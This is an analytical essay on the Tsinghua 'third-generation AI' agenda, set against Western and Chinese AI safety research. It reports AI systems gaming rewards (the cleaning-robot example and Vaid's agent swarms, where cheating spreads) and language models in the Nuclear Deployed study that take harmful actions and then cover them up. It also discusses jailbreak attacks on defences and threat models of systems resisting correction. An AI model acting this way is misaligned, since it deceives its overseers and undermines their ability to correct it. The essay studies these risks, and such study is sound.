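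The Tsinghua researchers concede that later attacks soon break many defences. Citing a news feature in *Nature*, they say an important reason is that deep learning only fits functions and lacks human-like understanding. Tramèr and colleagues found a simpler problem, that the defenders had tested with attacks that were too weak. A few more steps in the original test would have exposed the ensemble's failure, so it is little evidence that a lack of understanding was to blame. The 2020 paper presents both defences as successes and does not mention the later attacks on them, although the English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, includes Tramèr and colleagues in its reference list.

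Those particular defences are now dated, but the pattern has carried over to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences against prompts that make models break their rules or follow an intruder's instructions, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Robustness against a determined attacker remains unsolved, and a system that reasons with symbols would face the same problem. In the dual-space model, a network still turns pixels into the features behind each symbol, so an attacker who fools that network can give the reasoning component the wrong symbol, such as "dog" when the image shows no dog.

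### Looking inside networks

The Tsinghua group's explainability tools also work on ordinary networks. CNNVis shows experts the inner workings of an image-recognition network. Another method looks for the small part of a network that matters most for a given picture by attaching an adjustable gate to each channel and closing as many gates as it can while keeping the output close to the original. In the layers near the output, the pattern of open gates differed between object categories.

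Zhang and colleagues warn that explanations produced after training may not match what the network does. They prefer to build in understandable features from the start, as with the text-based penalty.

Research on language models has mostly gone the other way and looked for better explanations of finished models. One leading tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a very large dictionary:

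$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Researchers try to name a direction by looking at which texts activate it. They can then test the name by strengthening or suppressing the direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. This test partly answers the Tsinghua warning. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scaled the method up to GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million directions.

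This resembles the "raising" step in the dual-space model, because it turns vectors into units that people can name. But the names help only the researcher, since the model still computes with vectors. The method also casts doubt on evidence like the Tsinghua group's bird neuron. If features overlap, one neuron can contribute to many of them, and its strongest response may reveal only one.

Neurosymbolic researchers extract logical rules from a trained network. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb acknowledge that in a network with several layers, errors in the extracted rules can build up from one layer to the next, so a readable set of rules may describe the network inaccurately.

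### Does knowledge have to be built in?

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the classic case for the opposing view in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed-ended, unlike common sense.

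A harder test came in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

On one reading, learning at scale was enough. The models produced full proofs of olympiad problems, which demand long chains of exact reasoning, without a symbolic proof checker. Their developers didn't have to write mathematical knowledge into rules by hand, as Deep Blue's builders did for chess, although Google DeepMind gave its model a collection of worked solutions and some general hints.

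On the other reading, reliability still comes from symbols. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had written its olympiad proofs in Lean, a symbolic program that applies exact, human-written rules of inference and rejects any proof with an invalid step. The proofs of 2025 had no such check, so human graders had to look for mistakes. A network that writes proofs and a program that checks them form a hybrid much like Kautz's Type 3. Kautz now works on such hybrids, and the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* describes the goal as giving language models formal reasoning tools. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus reject the idea that scale is all AI needs and point out that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

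The two readings are compatible because they concern different claims. The results of 2025 are strong evidence against the claim that a machine needs hand-built knowledge to reason well. AlphaProof supports the narrower claim that an exact symbolic check makes a learned system's output more dependable. Such a check falls short of third-generation AI, since Lean contains rules of logic but no common sense or concepts formed through perception. It also works only where people can state precisely what counts as correct. Mathematicians can do that for a theorem, but nobody has written an equally precise definition of a dog that could be used to check a classifier's answer for the photograph of the Alps.

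## Reliability engineering or concern about loss of control

Mislabelling a photograph of the Alps does little harm in itself, but a system that acts on what it perceives can do more damage and go wrong in more ways. Reliability engineering aims to make a system perform its specified function dependably under the conditions it will meet. Alignment aims to make it pursue the goals and values that its designers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

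Any one of these can go wrong while the other two are in order. Imagine an AI system that runs a city's water pumps:

- Reliability fails if a frozen sensor misleads the system and it floods a street. The city gave it the right goal, and an engineer can switch it off.
- Alignment fails if the city rewards the system for low electricity bills and it cuts the water pressure in outlying districts every evening. It does this dependably, and the engineers can change the reward once they notice.
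- Control fails if the system works well and does what the city wants, but the engineers who could run the pumps by hand have all left. Nobody can now switch it off without cutting off the water.

Researchers who worry about loss of control usually have in mind a worse combination, in which a very capable system has the wrong goal and resists correction because correction would keep it from reaching that goal.

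### The dangers in the 2020 paper

The dangers that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail are error, opacity and attack, which all belong to reliability engineering. They say neural machine translation makes fewer errors than older methods but can still make serious ones, and they suggest adding linguistic knowledge. They also worry that many versions of a very large model can do equally well on the training data but differ widely on new data.

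The list of aims in their abstract does not include control, although Chinese leaders had for years used the phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The omission is a small clue at most, because the official phrase seems to have had little to do with AI escaping human control. Sheehan (2024) writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the phrase's context pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI.

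The section on reinforcement learning is better evidence. A machine in state $s$ follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, and receives a reward $r$ after each action. The value of the policy is the total reward it can expect to collect:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+1+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big], \qquad \pi^{*}(s) = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s)$$

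The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The aim of learning is to find $\pi^*$, the policy with the highest value.

The Tsinghua paper takes the reward in reinforcement learning as given. It notes that the method has succeeded mainly in games, which it calls relatively simple because the machine can see the whole situation, the feedback is certain and the rules are explicit. A game also supplies the right goal, since winning is exactly what the designers want, but the paper does not mention this.

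They then describe three open problems. Real systems observe only part of their surroundings, researchers lack efficient ways to build in expert knowledge, and problems in which several agents compete or cooperate require game theory. None of these problems concerns a wrongly specified reward. In their own work, they used expert knowledge, for example, to narrow the range of actions that a program considers in first-person shooter games, which helps the program find good actions sooner but does not help anyone define a good outcome.

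Amodei, Olah and colleagues had made that difficulty central four years earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). One of their five problems is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. The designers intend one reward but write down another, and training finds the policy that is best for the written one. A more capable system can find more ways to raise the written reward without raising the intended one, so adding knowledge and reasoning could make the problem worse.

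The other four problems are harmful side effects, supervision that takes too much time or money to carry out often, safe exploration, and conditions that differ from training. The last two are close to concerns in the Tsinghua paper. But the Tsinghua paper does not discuss how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. It describes how AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, surpassed the best human Go players, and presents this only as progress. It even treats the possibility of a conscious machine as an uncertainty of the research rather than a danger.

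This makes the paper a work of reliability engineering. That doesn't show what its authors believe, since a review of technical methods can leave out risks they take seriously.

### Zhang's statements on control

Zhang has talked about loss of control elsewhere, most strikingly in November 2022, at a conference in Wuzhen a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. In Logogram's translation from the Chinese, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots' intelligence approached or surpassed their own, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". *Experts* (Cui, 2022), a China Daily report from the conference, gives a milder version: "it appears as though we've started to lose control sooner than expected".

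His examples suggest that he partly meant unreliable systems rather than machines nobody can stop. Cui reports him saying that AI can slip out of its user's control and deliver biased or inaccurate information, that systems under attack may act destructively, and that deepfakes have had a huge impact on society. In these cases people cannot predict or guarantee what a neural network will produce, but they can still switch it off. His concern largely repeats the 2020 complaint about fragility and opacity in stronger words.

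Zhang goes further in other remarks. According to Cui, he has called for measures against losing control of "potentially sentient robots", so that science fiction does not come true. Logogram quotes him as saying that people will lose control of machines that surpass them in intelligence, and that such machines need restriction and regulation. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops *zhuguan yishi* (主观意识), "subjective consciousness". Logogram takes this to mean long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan strategically. On that reading, Zhang's concern is close to Western worries about loss of control, but he may simply have meant consciousness.

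Zhang also sees a tension between intelligence and control. He has said that machines cannot become intelligent if they completely obey people, and that they need some freedom and initiative. According to Cui, he asked for "liberty and autonomy" for the AI industry, which may be a garbled version of the same point. This tension is awkward for the third-generation agenda, which relies on one design for both intelligence and safety. If greater intelligence also means less obedience, the design could make machines both more dependable and harder to control.

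Zhang's proposed solutions lie mostly outside the agenda. For accidents, he recommended rigorous evaluation, supervision throughout research, development and use, and remedies prepared in advance. For deliberate misuse, he wanted legal constraints and public scrutiny. He has also called for international cooperation and common standards. None of these measures depends on combining symbolic methods with neural networks, so his concern about control is real but has little connection to his technical programme.

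### The group's later work on alignment

Zhu's group continued to study attacks after moving on to language models. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, includes a study by the group and RealAI of how well the chatbots Bard and GPT-4V withstood doctored images. The survey also covers an attack the group developed on teams of AI agents, in which a simulated team of chatbots probes the target at several levels.

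By 2025 the word "alignment" was appearing in the titles. In *STAIR: Improving Safety Alignment with Introspective Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Dong Yinpeng (the lead author of the attack behind the Alps picture) and others tried to make language models reason about a request before they answer or refuse it. The method has three parts:

1. The model learns to write its analysis as a series of explicit steps.
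2. A search explores different ways to continue the reasoning and scores the results. Safe answers score higher than unsafe ones, and being helpful raises the score of a safe answer but lowers that of an unsafe one. The model then trains on comparisons between better and worse steps.
3. A second model learns to judge partial answers and can guide a further search when the system is in use.

With this extra search, the trained model resisted common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) about as well as Claude 3.5, a leading model at the time.

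*RealSafe-R1* (2025), by Dong and others, applies a simpler method to smaller versions of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers instructed DeepSeek-R1 to reason about safety and refuse harmful requests, collected 15,000 of its responses, and trained the smaller models on them. The models became better at refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks while keeping their reasoning ability.

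Both papers address alignment in the sense that they train a model to follow its developers' values when a user wants something else. They focus on the danger from people with bad intentions and do not test whether a model would pursue a goal of its own, deceive its developers or resist correction. They also do not use the dual-space design, since a neural network generates the reasoning as text. The group has extended its work from robustness to misuse, but not to loss of control in these papers.

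### Three test cases

The agenda is best suited to a case like an altered road sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A neural network misread it in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. A dual-space system could identify the sign's parts, such as its eight sides, red background and lettering, and use the knowledge that speed limit signs do not look like that. An attacker could still try to fool the network that finds the parts, but would have to make it misread several of them in ways that fit the same wrong sign. The car needs better perception, and its goal is not in dispute.

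The agenda is less useful when AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

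The Tsinghua robustness defences are meant to make a system ignore changes that should not matter, such as faint noise in a picture. This case could also be called a lack of robustness, because a single example changed the agents' behaviour so much, but agents that work together have to pay attention to what their teammates do, so a filter cannot simply remove it. Explainability would help supervisors notice the cheating, but they would also need an effective response, and rejection did not work well. The designers could write a symbolic rule against cheating and check every action against it. They would first have to define cheating, and reward hacking exploits the cases that a definition of success leaves out.

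Vaid's experiments show an alignment failure that spreads, but not loss of control, since people could stop the agents at any time. The experiments also show that an obvious form of correction can fail, which matters for control if the same thing happens outside experiments.

The hardest case for the agenda is a robust and explainable system with the wrong goal. Suppose engineers rebuild the city's pump system as a third-generation system but keep its reward for low electricity bills. It now copes with frozen sensors and resists hackers, so it cuts the pressure in the outlying districts more reliably than before. Its explanations also show that it does this to save electricity, so an engineer who reads them can see the mistake and correct the reward.

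This works only as long as the engineer understands the explanation, can trust it and has the power to act on it. All three become doubtful when a system is more capable than its supervisors. Robustness may even be an obstacle, since a system that resists interference has to distinguish an attacker who wants to change its behaviour from an operator with the right to do so. The agenda has no account of how the system would tell them apart.

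### Chinese research on loss of control

None of this reflects a general Chinese view of AI safety. Huang Tiejun of Peking University and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of general AI in 2021, a year after the Tsinghua proposal. According to Logogram, they trace the risks to three sources: uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". The Tsinghua proposal also covers problems with interpretability and reliability, but it contains no comparable concern about control.

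One of Huang's co-authors was Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has briefed China's top leaders on AI. Sheehan reports that the paper describes an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people, and warns that the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. The paper's proposals for countermeasures are weaker. Logogram points out that it recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then calls this extremely difficult and says only a copy of the whole human brain would work. Still, Huang's paper discusses the problem, which the Tsinghua paper leaves out.

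Other Tsinghua scientists have been explicit about it as well. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, began to raise AI safety in public talks around 2020, according to Sheehan. In 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superhuman AI.)

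Yao and Zhang Yaqin, also of Tsinghua, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. All four signed the declaration from the fifth meeting, in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration deals mainly with cyberattacks and biological misuse but also warns of a potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. Zhang Yaqin's technical programme is very close to Zhang Bo's, so researchers who prefer hybrid systems can evidently still differ on which dangers matter most.

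Concordia AI's survey covers Chinese research more broadly. It found nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of frontier models (mainly the most capable general-purpose models) in the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month in the preceding seven months. Alignment was the most common subject, and work on interpreting these models was relatively scarce. The survey leaves out papers on smaller models, including much of the older research on robustness and explainability, so it cannot show how Chinese safety research as a whole is divided among topics. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI's 2026 edition counted 57 papers that April.

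Some of this work deals directly with supervision and deception. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a Chinese proposal for overseeing superhuman AI in which people judge critiques of a system's answers, or critiques of those critiques, instead of the answers themselves. People often found this easier and more accurate, but current models were poor at critiquing their own work.

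The same newsletter describes *Nuclear Deployed*, a study with a senior Tsinghua co-author, Xu Wei. *Nuclear Deployed* ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 language models made decisions in situations such as wars and pandemics. Many models chose harmful actions on their own and then tried to cover them up. Models that were better at reasoning were often more dangerous and more prone to deceive. The models tested reasoned without the grounded symbols that the Tsinghua agenda calls for, but the result is a reason not to assume that better reasoning will make models safer.

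Observers disagree about how far the concern extends beyond researchers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments. Concordia AI called them the strongest collective position on safety yet from Chinese industry. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats them as a perfect example of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western views. The commitments partly support both readings, since they include research on the safety of advanced AI agents alongside testing, data security and infrastructure protection. *Anquan* can cover all of these, so the word alone does not show which risks a signatory has in mind.

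Government attention has grown since then. MIRI quotes President Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". But a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, gives medium-to-low priority to the risk of general AI escaping human control, because it considers this possible but unlikely in the near term.

### Western work that combines the two

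Western research does not fall on one side either. Most of the work on adversarial examples that broke the Tsinghua group's defences is reliability and security research, with no theory of runaway machines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Bengio and Russell, goes further and uses the methods of reliability engineering against catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The proposal has three components:

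1. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

In simplified form, the verifier tries to establish

$$\Pr\nolimits_{W}(\text{the system violates } S) \le \epsilon$$

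where $W$ is the world model, $S$ the specification and $\epsilon$ a small probability that people are willing to accept. For the city's pumps, $S$ could require enough pressure in every district. Low bills would then no longer justify cutting off the suburbs.

Like third-generation AI, this approach uses explicit knowledge and exact reasoning to make learned systems dependable. It differs in using a specification, which is absent from the Tsinghua agenda. The specification $S$ and the world model $W$ are also the parts most open to objection. If $S$ omits a kind of harm, or $W$ omits a way of causing harm, the proof can be valid and the system still dangerous. Nobody knows how to write either one for a system that acts freely across the whole world, so the method looks most promising for narrower tasks.

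*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023), led by researchers at Peking University, treats reliability as part of alignment and gives alignment four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. The Tsinghua paper has a detailed programme for robustness and interpretability, but none for controllability (keeping a system under human direction) or ethicality (making it follow human values).
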